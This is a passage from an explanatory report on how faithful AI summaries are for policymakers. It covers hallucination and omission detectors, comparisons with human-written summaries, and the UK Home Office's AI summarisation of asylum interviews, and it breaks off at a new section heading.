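For a single submission to a minister, GPT-6 Sol's pattern is better, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed error could be serious. A team with thousands of consultation summaries might soon ignore a judge if three-quarters of its flags are false alarms. Perplexity Decider would also be cheaper, at 9 cents for the whole task against $10.97 for GPT-6 Sol.

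A judge's stated confidence is of limited help in deciding which verdicts to check. Liu and colleagues found that the decision models' probabilities were overconfident and only moderately good at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. The GPT-6 models were even more overconfident.

RAGTruth is an easy setting because its documents are short and its errors come from 2023 models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which may have made more obvious mistakes than current models do. The scores also show little sign of progress. GPT-4o, released in 2024, reached 85% on RAGTruth's summaries. That test covered fewer kinds of text, and its prompt let the model reason before answering, so it doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is worse. Faulty labels may also hold scores down. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found that label noise hurts detection,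 that current detectors still fall well short of what is possible, and that a plain model judge competes well with more elaborate methods.

*LongNovel* (2026), published in August, covers longer documents. Its 600 test summaries describe passages of Chinese and English fiction that are 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long, and half contain errors. Models made some of the errors while summarizing normally, and the researchers had other models insert the rest. The table shows balanced accuracy.

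| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79% | 77% | 81% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 50% | 39% | 42% | 31% |

LongNovel reports that models tend to judge summaries less accurately as documents get longer. Accuracy fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several older models, but not for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A decline therefore no longer looks inevitable, though with only 100 summaries at each of the two longest lengths, the margins of error are about eight or nine points either way. Even the best judge was wrong about one summary in six, but the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

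MiniCheck did no better than guessing on the shortest texts and worse on the longer ones. It could score below 50% because the researchers counted unusable answers as wrong. The longest texts do not fit in its context window of about 32,000 tokens. An office that picked MiniCheck for its good results on short passages could find it almost useless on a long report.

Checking a long summary piece by piece had mixed results. The researchers matched short segments of the summary with passages from the novel and accepted the summary only if every segment passed. GPT-5.2 improved by one or two points, while the older DeepSeek V3 fell from 68% to 51% at 64,000 tokens. Small errors compound under this strict rule. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of good segments, a faithful summary with 20 segments passes only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. Averaging the segment scores would avoid this but would hide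 single errors, so the strict rule is practical only if the judge is very accurate on each segment.

A judge may also share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the summary. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* argues that a plausible invention can fool both. This seems likely, particularly if an office uses the same model for both jobs, but the argument comes from a paper that promotes a product. The FaithJudge researchers looked for favouritism and found little. As judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked its own answers second to o3-mini's, while the two other judges ranked Gemini's first.

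### Measuring what a summary leaves out

Omissions may now be the bigger problem in long summaries. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested twelve leading models of the time on summarizing legal cases whose documents often totaled more than 100,000 tokens. The models were more likely to omit key information than to invent it. They did well on simple items such as the filing date and worse on rare, complex ones such as settlements.

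Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect, so measuring omissions requires starting from the source and deciding which of its facts belonged in the summary. Researchers have tried several ways to decide this.

Dou and colleagues use a checklist of what every summary of a given type of document should mention, which an expert can write when the contents are predictable, as in a lawsuit. Their software agent then searches the case files for each item, using at least 36% fewer tokens than methods that work through all the text. A department could write a similar list for submissions, covering costs, conditions, dissent and the quality of the evidence. However, a checklist can't include facts that nobody expected, and a minister may need those most.

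*OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) instead uses a system trained on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. The system predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include, then flags important ones that an AI summary doesn't cover, at a cost of 3 to 13 cents per summary. It predicted the clinicians' choices better than a model judge did. Governments could try the same thing, since they have archives of old submissions and the papers behind them. But a system trained on officials' choices would not flag a type of caveat that officials had always left out.

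The simplest method is to ask a model what is missing. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared this with an entailment method and a question-answering method. Asking directly worked surprisingly well, but it was less robust and gave less detailed results. It also leaves the model to decide what is important. Trienes and colleagues found that models' judgments of importance matched experts' only loosely, so a model checking a summary could accept an omission for the same reason that the summarizer made it.

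COVERAGE-TRACE, from November 2026, tests one chosen fact at a time. It changes the fact in the source and measures how much less probable the summary becomes. Let ℓ(S | X) be the average log-probability per token that a language model gives to summary S after reading source X, and let X′ be the source with the fact changed. Then

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′).

If the program changes "working by March" to "working by June" in the Northgate paragraph, a summary that includes the March condition conflicts with the altered source. Its log-probability might fall from −1.20 to −1.50, a drop (Δ) of 0.30. The log-probability of a summary without the condition might fall only from −1.30 to −1.31, and a Δ as small as 0.01 suggests an omission.

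Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts, identical except that one summary in each pair omitted a reason, qualification, quantity or similar fact. They measured the probability that the metric ranks a randomly chosen summary with an omission as more suspect than one without, where 0.5 is guessing. Averaging over up to three changes to each fact gave 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the model. The best alternative, an entailment test on the single fact, reached 0.64.

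In a further test, rewording a fact without changing its meaning also made summaries less probable. After the researchers subtracted that effect from the effect of a single change, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, so much of the signal seems to come from matching words. The method also requires somebody to choose the fact, and an official who already knows that the March condition matters can look for it in the summary. The method would be more useful to a researcher who wants to compare many summaries on facts that experts have chosen in advance.

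### Which distortions each method can detect

Even a perfect entailment metric would catch a summary that strengthens or widens a claim but pass one that weakens or narrows it. It would reject "the estimate is too low" when the source says that it may be too low, but accept the reverse, because a statement that something is so implies that it may be so. Similarly, it would let a summary narrow a finding about all schools to primary schools, because a finding about all schools implies one about primary schools. The pairwise judge that Belem and colleagues used can measure changes in certainty in both directions.

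Researchers have tested detectors on these changes much less than on wrong names and numbers. *LongNovel* has eight types of error, including false causes and invented events, but none for changes in certainty or scope. Results on the RAND benchmark give some reason for concern, because systems often failed to distinguish partly true claims from true ones.

No general metric measures whether a summary keeps the balance of its source. Lee and colleagues come closer by counting decision flips, and Cunningham and colleagues by using argument maps, but both methods depend on language models, which make mistakes.

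The table's entries are based on how each method works and on the tests above, where available. ROUGE is the only older metric here that can penalize an omission, and only if the reference summary includes the missing point.

| Distortion | Word overlap (ROUGE) | Entailment (SummaC, AlignScore) | Question answering (QAGS) | Trained checkers (MiniCheck, Vectara) | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
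| Unsupported claim | No | Sometimes, with false alarms after rewording | If a question covers it | Often in short texts, unreliably in long ones | Usually, but some judges raise many false alarms |
| Contradiction | No, since one changed word barely affects the score | Sometimes, unless another passage seems to support the claim | Mainly wrong names and numbers | Often in short texts, unreliably in long ones | Usually, with more errors on long texts for some judges |
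| Omission | Only of points in the reference | No | Only if the questions come from the source | No | Only if told to check completeness, and then by the judge's own view of what matters |
| Overgeneralization | No | In theory | Only if a question asks about scope | In theory, but little tested | In theory, but they confuse partly true with true |
| Certainty distortion | No | In theory if the claim gets firmer, not if it gets weaker | Rarely, because the answer may stay the same | In theory if the claim gets firmer | Yes, roughly, if told to compare certainty |
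| Loss of balance | No | No | No | No | Only as part of a purpose-built test |

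## How AI summaries compare with summaries written by people

Defenders of AI summaries argue that these should be judged against what a person would have written, since no summary is perfect. To test this argument, people and models must summarize the same documents, and someone must judge both sets of summaries. Few studies have done this, and most of those measured how good readers thought the summaries were, which can differ greatly from how faithful they were.

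### The Australian trial

The best-known comparison is a trial commissioned by Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). ASIC hired Amazon Web Services to run it between 15 January and 16 February 2024, according to an ASIC statement quoted by interest.co.nz. The documents were submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Amazon tested several models and chose Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. The model was prompted to focus on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, and to include page references and context. It summarized only five submissions, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*.

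ASIC staff did the same task as the model, with the same instructions. Five other employees then scored the results without being told that a model had written some of them. Information Age (2024) reported that the staff's summaries earned 61 of 75 points (81%) and the model's earned 35 (47%). The model scored lower on every criterion. Assessors called some of its output "wordy and pointless" and complained of incorrect information, missed points and strange choices about what to highlight. They generally agreed that such summaries could create more work, because somebody would have to check them or because the original submissions presented the information better.

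The 47% is a mark for overall quality, so it doesn't mean more than half of the model's statements were wrong. ASIC's chair told a Senate committee that the AI summary "wasn't misleading, but it was bland", but Amazon's draft report said some of the summaries did contain misleading information.

Five submissions and five assessors are too few for a precise comparison, and the testers had only a week to tune the model and its prompts. Three assessors said afterwards that they had suspected an AI trial. The staff probably also had an advantage because they knew their own agency and could tell which references to it mattered. Officials who summarize documents for ministers often have the same advantage, which makes the trial more realistic, but it also means that the gap reflects knowledge of the agency as well as writing skill.

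The model tested, Llama 2, is now outdated. It could take in about 4,000 tokens at once, or roughly six pages by OpenAI's conversion, and several more promising models appeared during the five-week trial. Amazon wrote in its report that it had tested "one particular AI model (Llama2-70B) at one point in time", in a passage quoted by Johnson (2024), in *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI because they understand the task*. Citing the 47% as evidence about the tools of late 2026 ignores that warning. The report's finding that specific instructions produced better summaries than generic ones may still apply.

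### Briefing notes and policy briefs

In *The End of the Policy Analyst*, Safaei and Longo (2024) compared three kinds of briefing notes, the short papers that officials write to support a decision: notes written by a language model, notes written by people, and notes drafted by a model and edited by a person. Two panels of retired senior public servants graded the notes, and only one panel knew that a model was involved. According to Safaei's thesis of the same title, the panelists took the standpoint of a senior decision-maker, such as a deputy minister.

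The model could not produce useful briefings on its own, but the judges' feedback suggested that its notes might usefully supplement an analyst's work. The result is even more dated than the Australian one, since the thesis lists GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, among its keywords. The model also had to gather information from databases in response to a brief prompt, which is harder than condensing a supplied document.

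The experiment's design is more useful than its result. In many offices, the realistic alternative to an unedited AI summary is now a model's draft corrected by an official, which most comparisons leave out. Retired officials are also better placed than most annotators to judge what a minister needs.

In 2023, Kim, Koo and Jung gave a single discussion paper from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) to an ordinary chatbot, a retrieval system, and a custom program that analysed the paper's structure before writing a brief. They reported in *Can we trust large language models to summarize food policy research papers* that none of the briefs fully captured the paper's intent. Defenders of AI summaries object to this standard of perfection because a brief written by a person might not have fully captured the intent either.

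Other studies have the same limitation. Students at the Australian National University used ChatGPT to write briefs to a minister and found that it misrepresented data and made factual errors, according to ANU's *AI has policymaking potential, but it can't brief a minister*. The exercise collected students' experiences with the tool and did not establish whether people make fewer errors. The RAND benchmark's scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well a busy analyst would do on the same claims. One part of that project does favour people, since Abdurahaman and colleagues tried to have AI write the test claims but had to refine or correct much of its output.

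Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *Sci2Pol*, had expert writing to compare with. They collected 85 scientific papers whose authors had also published a brief for policymakers, mostly in journals such as *Nature Energy* and *Nature Climate Change*. From examples that experts had reviewed, they identified four weaknesses in briefs written by models:

- The briefs often left out essential details, including quantitative findings, methods and context.
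- They sometimes contained numbers or causal claims that were not in the paper.
- The language was often too technical or wordy for policymakers.
- Recommendations tended to be vague and weakly supported by evidence.

The first weakness can be serious even if every sentence in a brief is true. Suppose a paper finds that a subsidy would cut emissions by 12% if electricity stays cheap and by 4% if it doesn't (these figures are invented). A brief that mentions only that the subsidy cuts emissions leaves out both numbers and the fact that the effect depends on electricity prices. The minister may need that information to decide whether the subsidy is worth its cost.

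Wu and colleagues then tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the models' briefs, using the paper and the expert's brief as guides. Average scores for writing briefs and their sections from the full paper ranged from 66 to 87 out of 100, with Grok 3 highest. The models also summarized short sets of passages that the researchers had selected as relevant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked second on this task but eleventh at writing from the full paper. The scoring rules for the two tasks differed, but the change in rank suggests that condensing a chosen passage and finding the important passages in a long document are partly separate skills. A department that tests models on short extracts could therefore pick the wrong one for long reports.

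Wu and colleagues also trained three open models on 639 more examples. At writing from the full paper, the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved most, from 66 to 78. Gemma 3 12B rose from 77 to 79, but Gemma 3 27B, which had started highest, fell from 85 to 82. Gemma 3 27B still narrowly overtook the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on the benchmark's overall average, mainly because its score for summarizing selected passages rose from 75 to 86.

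The experts in *Sci2Pol* were an unusually strong human standard because they were summarizing their own research. An official condensing somebody else's impact assessment knows less about it than the person who wrote it. But researchers also have a reason to make their findings sound important, so their briefs may not be as faithful as possible.

### Accuracy, usefulness and preference

*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, June 2026) measured accuracy and usefulness separately. Ten specialists each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words, with citations. Three models (a version of Anthropic's Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) answered the same questions using software that searched a medical database and summarized the abstracts it found. Each specialist then graded all four answers to five of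 the other questions without knowing who had written them.

For the first three qualities in the table, graders started at 10 and took off a point for each flaw. They gave usefulness a single rating from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
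| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

Sonnet was as correct as the specialists, but graders preferred the specialist's answer in 26 of 50 cases, about twice as often as expected by chance. The gap in usefulness between the specialists and Sonnet was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), so it could be real, but 50 gradings are too few to be sure. Graders valued details such as drug doses, good references and signs of clinical experience. They identified the specialist's answer 64% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

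Sonnet and the specialists had nearly identical scores for correctness but made different mistakes. Specialists lost an average of 0.18 points for misinterpreting the literature. If the deductions simply add up, Sonnet lost about 0.58 for this, but it lost fewer points than the specialists for content that graders considered fabricated. Some of the specialists' "fabricated" content may have been their own clinical judgement, stated without a reference. Including such judgement could lower an expert's score for accuracy but raise it for usefulness. An official's summary could have this problem too, since a minister may value the official's judgement but needs to know which statements come from the document.

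The specialists and the models also worked from different material, because the software gave the models only abstracts. Both answered questions from a body of research rather than summarizing one long report. The study is good evidence that a capable model can match experts on correctness in short medical answers, but weaker evidence about AI summaries of a document such as a 300-page risk assessment.

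Readers can also prefer a model's writing to a person's. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 experts rated GPT's plans for storing and sharing medical research data significantly higher than human-written examples from the NIH, the American medical research agency. Only three recognized GPT's plan as a model's work. But these plans were new documents with no source to misrepresent, so the experts' preference has little bearing on whether a model's summaries are faithful.

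In *Man vs. machine*, Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026) tested readers who more closely resemble officials. They recruited 366 people in 11 countries through IFPRI's mailing lists and social media accounts, and 35% of them said they had high potential to influence policy. Each person read a blog post, written by either a researcher or GPT-4, about a research paper. Keenan and colleagues randomly told participants that AI or people had written the post, so some were told the wrong author.

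Readers rated GPT-4's posts about 5% to 6% lower than those written by people, though the evidence for a difference was weak. The gap almost disappeared when readers were correctly told that AI had written the post. They rated ten qualities, including title, tone, length and clarity of the recommendations, but not accuracy. Their general impression seems to have affected the individual ratings, because they rated GPT-4's posts lower for visual presentation even though the format was the same. The researchers collected the ratings between October 2023 and March 2024, so the study is about as old as the Australian trial, despite its recent publication.

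Ratings like these can't show whether a summary is safe to act on, because a reader who hasn't seen the source document may rate a summary higher for being short and clear when it has left out a caveat.

### How often people exaggerate

Distortion by people has been studied for longer and more extensively than distortion by models. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the research papers they described and 668 related news stories. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015.

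Both studies counted a text as exaggerated if it gave stronger or more direct advice than the paper, turned a correlation in the paper into a firmer claim about cause, or applied the paper's findings about animals or cells to people. For example, if a paper reported that wine drinkers had higher rates of cancer, a release saying that wine increases the risk of cancer would count. The table shows how often each kind of exaggeration occurred among the texts where it was possible.

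| Exaggeration | Press releases, 2011 | Press releases, 2014–15 | News, 2011 | News, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 51% | 36% | 55% |
| Claims about cause | 33% | 27% | 39% | 49% |
| Animal findings applied to people | 36% | 21% | 47% | 33% |

These rates are broadly consistent with an earlier study cited by Sumner and colleagues, in which raters judged 29% of 200 medical press releases from 2005 to be exaggerated. The figures for advice are the least reliable. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a press officer who sensibly warned against eating too much would count as exaggerating. The figures for cause are more relevant to policy summaries and suggest that university press offices strengthened about three claims in ten.

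The models that Belem and colleagues tested made 15% to 50% of scientific findings sound firmer when rewriting them as newspaper reports. The press offices' rate falls within that range, but the measures differ too much to show which is worse. Sumner and colleagues looked only at the main claims from studies that found correlations, and rated each on a seven-point scale from no stated relationship to outright cause.

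People also pass on each other's exaggerations. In the 2011 data, 81% of news stories exaggerated a claim about cause when the press release had done so, compared with 18% when it hadn't. About 35% of the stories came from exaggerated releases. Out of 100 stories, that implies about 28 exaggerated ones from those releases (35 × 0.81) and 12 from the rest (65 × 0.18), so around 70% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. The study could not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the stories, but this is plausible. An office that has a model summarize a press release or a departmental digest may therefore get a summary that is faithful to that text but misrepresents the original research.

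Press officers and journalists want attention, so they are a poor comparison for an official preparing a submission. The medical specialists in Peters and Chin-Yee's study did not state findings significantly more broadly than the articles they summarized. A model could be more faithful than a university press office but less faithful than a specialist, so whether it meets the "human standard" depends on whom it would replace.

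Even people who care about accuracy can write inaccurate summaries. Researchers can check the abstracts they write against their own papers, yet *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* found that abstracts were often inconsistent with the papers. Across 17 earlier reviews and surveys, the median rate of inconsistency was 39%, with results ranging from 4% to 78%. Some of these inconsistencies were minor, so the median does not measure how many abstracts were seriously misleading.

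### Official summaries and the reports behind them

Official summaries for policymakers can depart from the full report for political reasons. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, publishes a summary with each of its major reports, and governments must approve every line. At the approval session in March 2023, much of the draft came word for word from the underlying reports, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). Copying text preserves its hedges, but delegates still had to agree on which findings were most important.

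That choice gives governments some control over the message. Finland wanted the 2023 summary to identify fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but the line was left out after Saudi Arabia objected, according to a journalist's account in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. The scientists had more success in 2013, when governments approved the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit while keeping warming below a given level. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that opposed referring to cumulative emissions, and the budget was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved, as *Changing climate change* describes.

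These examples show how people can distort a summary on purpose, but they can't provide an error rate to compare with a model's. One advantage of the human process is that delegates knew what they were arguing about, and outsiders later learned which countries had objected. When a model leaves out a finding, there may be no argument to report and nobody who knows that the finding was a candidate for inclusion.

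Even this much review doesn't ensure that politicians understand the summary. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* found that British members of parliament tended to underestimate how soon emissions need to peak. The IPCC summary may not be to blame, since some of them may never have read it. The researchers note that surprisingly little is known about how well parliamentarians understand the key messages of IPCC summaries.

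## What happens when the decision-maker reads only the summary

Few organizations record what their decision-makers have read, so there is little direct evidence about people who act on an AI summary alone. The best-documented case is Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, where caseworkers who decide asylum claims now receive an AI summary of the claimant's interview. They must also read the full transcript, but a busy caseworker may rely on the summary alone, and a wrong refusal can send somebody back to persecution.

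### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office first tried its Asylum Case Summarisation tool in two decision-making units. The tool condenses each interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document that helps a caseworker learn the case or return to it after a gap. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the results.

Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers could use it. They removed 9% because of inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary. Of the caseworkers who used the approved summaries, 23% were still not fully confident in the information. Only 26 people answered the survey, so this presumably means six people, and the true share among all users could easily be anywhere between 11% and 42%.

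Most respondents still liked the tool. About 77% felt it helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it, though only 42% thought the summary contained the right amount of information.

The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. Reviewers examined a sample of decisions made with and without the tool and approved a similar share of each. This is weak evidence, because the two groups of caseworkers decided different cases and logged only 334 with the tool and 95 without it. Even if the reviewers had examined all of those cases and approved about half, the difference between the groups would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. They examined only some of them, so the real margin was wider.

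A bigger problem is that the specialists had already removed the faulty summaries, so the pilot tested how checked summaries affect decisions. Specialists check almost none of the summaries that caseworkers now receive.

### What the later checks found

The tool went live for all caseworkers on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister responsible (Norris, 2026). Much of what is known about its performance since then comes from a six-month investigation by the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. According to the group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the tool runs on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

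Between April and July, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from the live tool. Of these, 139 passed and 45 failed, Illingworth reports, which leaves 19 that apparently did neither. The failure rate is 45 ÷ 203, or 22.2%. If the 203 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is

0.222 ± 1.96 × √(0.222 × 0.778 ÷ 203) = 0.222 ± 0.057,

or roughly 17% to 28%. It is uncertain whether the sample was random, because the Home Office refused to tell the Open Rights Group how it tests the tool's quality. If specialists picked cases they expected to be difficult, the rate for all summaries would be lower.

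Summaries that fail or raise a concern go to a second review. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries at this stage and failed 30, which is 15% of the original 203, with an interval of about 10% to 20%. The Open Rights Group's full report describes both the 22% and the 15% as "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

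However, the figures don't show that the summaries got worse, because "failed" meant something different in the pilot.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live tool, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All of them, before use | 203 |
| Grounds for rejection | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for factual consistency |
| Whether leaving out a key fact is enough | Yes | Not by itself |
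| Share rejected | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% after the second |

Specialists mark the live tool's summaries on five criteria. One of them, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. A summary that omitted a key fact should therefore have been removed in the pilot but might pass now, unless the omission led a specialist to judge it useless. An accurate but rambling summary could fail now and might have passed in the pilot. The change in standard could have raised or lowered the failure rate.

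Even so, specialists rejected about one in seven to one in five of the summaries they checked, by the Home Office's own standard. That is a poor result for a tool that caseworkers use in asylum decisions, even if it is no worse than the pilot's.

The claim that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries is uncertain. The Open Rights Group divided the 203 checked summaries by an estimated 70,000 cases, which is four times the Home Office's monthly average of 17,515. But the tool went live at the end of April, and three months of cases would be about 52,500, which makes the share 0.4%. Not every case will have produced a summary in that period either, and the Home Office has not disclosed how many did. If only 20,000 did, the share would be 1%.

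Specialists can catch faults only in the summaries they look at, so on any of these estimates, about 99% or more of the faulty summaries reached caseworkers without a specialist seeing them. The small share reviewed does not make the 22% unreliable, since a random sample of 203 gives nearly the same margin of error for 20,000 summaries as for 70,000.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 15% of even 20,000 summaries were faulty, there would have been 3,000 to report. Illingworth reasonably points out that voluntary reporting always understates problems. Some caseworkers may have noticed a fault without reporting it, but it would be more worrying if others hadn't noticed.

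The Home Office checks its other AI tool, Asylum Policy Search, even less. The tool finds and summarizes official information about the countries that claimants come from. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped.

### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

The government's main defence is that the summary is only an aid. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that quality checks ask whether they considered every document submitted. According to Illingworth, Norris cited this safeguard again in a June letter, and Turley confirmed it in August. In October, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the tools help caseworkers navigate records and "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's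 *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The spokesperson also said the department had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

Caseworkers still have a duty to read the transcript, but there seem to be no published figures on how often they do. The quality checks are indirect evidence at best, because a reviewer can see whether a decision refers to the interview but not whether the caseworker read all 50 pages of the transcript. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed for the pilot thought the summary had influenced their decisions. This is also weak evidence, because someone whose summary left out an important fact would not feel influenced by the omission.

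Critics see a contradiction between the duty to read everything and the promise to save time. In the pilot, caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 minutes with it. Illingworth argues that the tool can save this time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. But at an ordinary 250 words a minute, a person can read about 12,000 words in 49 minutes, so caseworkers could have read many transcripts in full. The summary may also have replaced a second reading rather than the first, since caseworkers described it as a refresher. The saving is consistent with skipping parts of the transcript but doesn't prove it.

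Working conditions are more concerning. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) examined the system in the second half of 2025, before the summaries were in general use. About 84% of the caseworkers who answered a survey believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. Managers had raised productivity targets in July 2025, when no core unit was meeting its quality targets. In the year to May 2025, 42% of caseworkers left, typically after about 11 months in the job. Caseworkers who are new and short of time have the most to gain from reading a summary instead of a transcript, but they are probably the least able to tell when it has missed something.

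The inspection also casts doubt on the quality checks that ministers rely on. By Tuckett's calculation, only 54% of decisions achieved one of the top two quality scores, against a target of 75%, though the Home Office put the figure at 62%. Some units were not checking whether their quality reviewers were doing a good job. Where units did check, only 38% of the reviewers' assessments were satisfactory. The summaries did not cause these problems, but the problems weaken a defence that depends on quality checks.

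Inspectors also found that some caseworkers had asked claimants to limit their answers and had not explored important facts properly. Those facts would be missing from the full transcript as well as from a faithful summary, so a caseworker who read the original would recover only what the model had left out.

The Open Rights Group found that the average number of initial decisions each month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. This makes the government's efficiency claims harder to believe, but it is weak evidence about whether caseworkers are skipping transcripts on a large scale. Skipping them might lead to more decisions, but staffing, policy and the mix of cases also affect these numbers.

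The borders inspectorate has not confirmed that it will investigate the question, but it has asked the Open Rights Group for more information about the tools while it chooses next year's inspection topics.

### The claimant's chance to correct a mistake

Claimants cannot correct a mistake in the summary, because the Home Office does not show it to them or tell them that AI has summarized their interviews. The department says this is because the summary is an additional aid and does not replace the transcript. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, claimants also receive no details of the department's processes or tools, and the introduction of AI has not changed this.

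In March 2026, barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson argued that the Home Office's use of AI in asylum cases is likely to be unlawful (Open Rights Group, *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*). Their opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), is legal argument commissioned by the Open Rights Group, a campaigning organization, and no court has ruled on it. The barristers accept that using AI in asylum cases can be lawful with proper safeguards if a person makes the decision. They also accept that a caseworker who uses the AI summary but properly considers the whole transcript has met the duty to weigh all the relevant evidence.

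The law requires the caseworker to consider every relevant fact personally, and the barristers argue that having a model process those facts is not enough. If the caseworker relies on a summary that omits a relevant fact, the decision may be unlawful because the caseworker never considered it. If the summary gets a fact wrong, the decision may rest on a material error.

Two of the barristers' other arguments depend less directly on what the caseworker read. The first is that, because so much is at stake, fairness gives claimants a right to know that AI is being used and to see the summary before the decision, so that they can correct it. This argument would be less persuasive if the Home Office could prove that caseworkers read every transcript, since a court might then see the summary as little more than an official's private notes.

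The other argument is about data protection. A summary of a claimant's interview contains personal data, often about their religion, politics or sexuality. British law requires such data to be accurate and gives people the right to see it and have mistakes corrected. An immigration exemption applies only where using these rights would be likely to prejudice immigration control or related investigations, and the barristers cannot foresee how it would apply here. A claimant who doesn't know the summary exists is unlikely to ask for a correction.

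The barristers compare the caseworker with a judge managing a long court case. They think a summary of years of correspondence could be invaluable to the judge, because the parties can point out at a hearing if it missed an important letter. An asylum claimant has no such chance before the decision. A minister reading a summary of a risk assessment is often in the caseworker's position. In the invented Northgate example, the chief engineer would object immediately to a summary that left out the engineer's dissent, but may never see what the minister reads.

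### Why a missing claim is harder to question

Suppose a claimant tells her interviewer that the police detained her twice. She explains that she left the second detention out of her first statement because an officer had threatened her family. One AI summary of the interview dates the first detention to 1924. Another gets the date right but omits her explanation.

A caseworker who knew nothing else about the case would still question the first summary, because the date is absurd. The second summary looks complete, but the model left out the claimant's explanation, recorded in the transcript, of why her two accounts differ. The caseworker might conclude that she had changed her story and find her less credible.

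A reader can test a claim against general knowledge or the rest of the summary, or search the source document for a name or number, but an omission leaves nothing to test and no obvious word to search for. In the pilot, the summaries did not even show where in the transcript their claims came from, because the designers left out references to keep the tool simple.

The reader can still ask how likely it is that something is missing. Let c be the chance that a document of a certain type contains a dissenting view, and let d be the chance that the model drops the dissent if there is one. If the model never invents a dissent, then after reading a summary without one, the chance that the document contains one is

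cd ÷ (cd + 1 − c).

Suppose 30% of project risk assessments contain a dissent. If the model summarizing them omits half of the dissents, the chance that a summary with no dissent came from an assessment that had one is 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 18%. If the model omits only a tenth, the chance is about 4%. A minister who reads one summary cannot tell which of these models wrote it.

Experience helps a reader estimate c. Someone who has read dozens of risk assessments knows that engineers often disagree with project teams and may ask why nobody did this time, while a new minister has less reason to ask. But experience with documents doesn't help estimate d, which someone has to measure by comparing many summaries with their sources. The Home Office's specialists collect similar data when they score relevance. Caseworkers would learn more about what their summaries leave out from those scores than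 from the pass rate.

### What experiments on readers add

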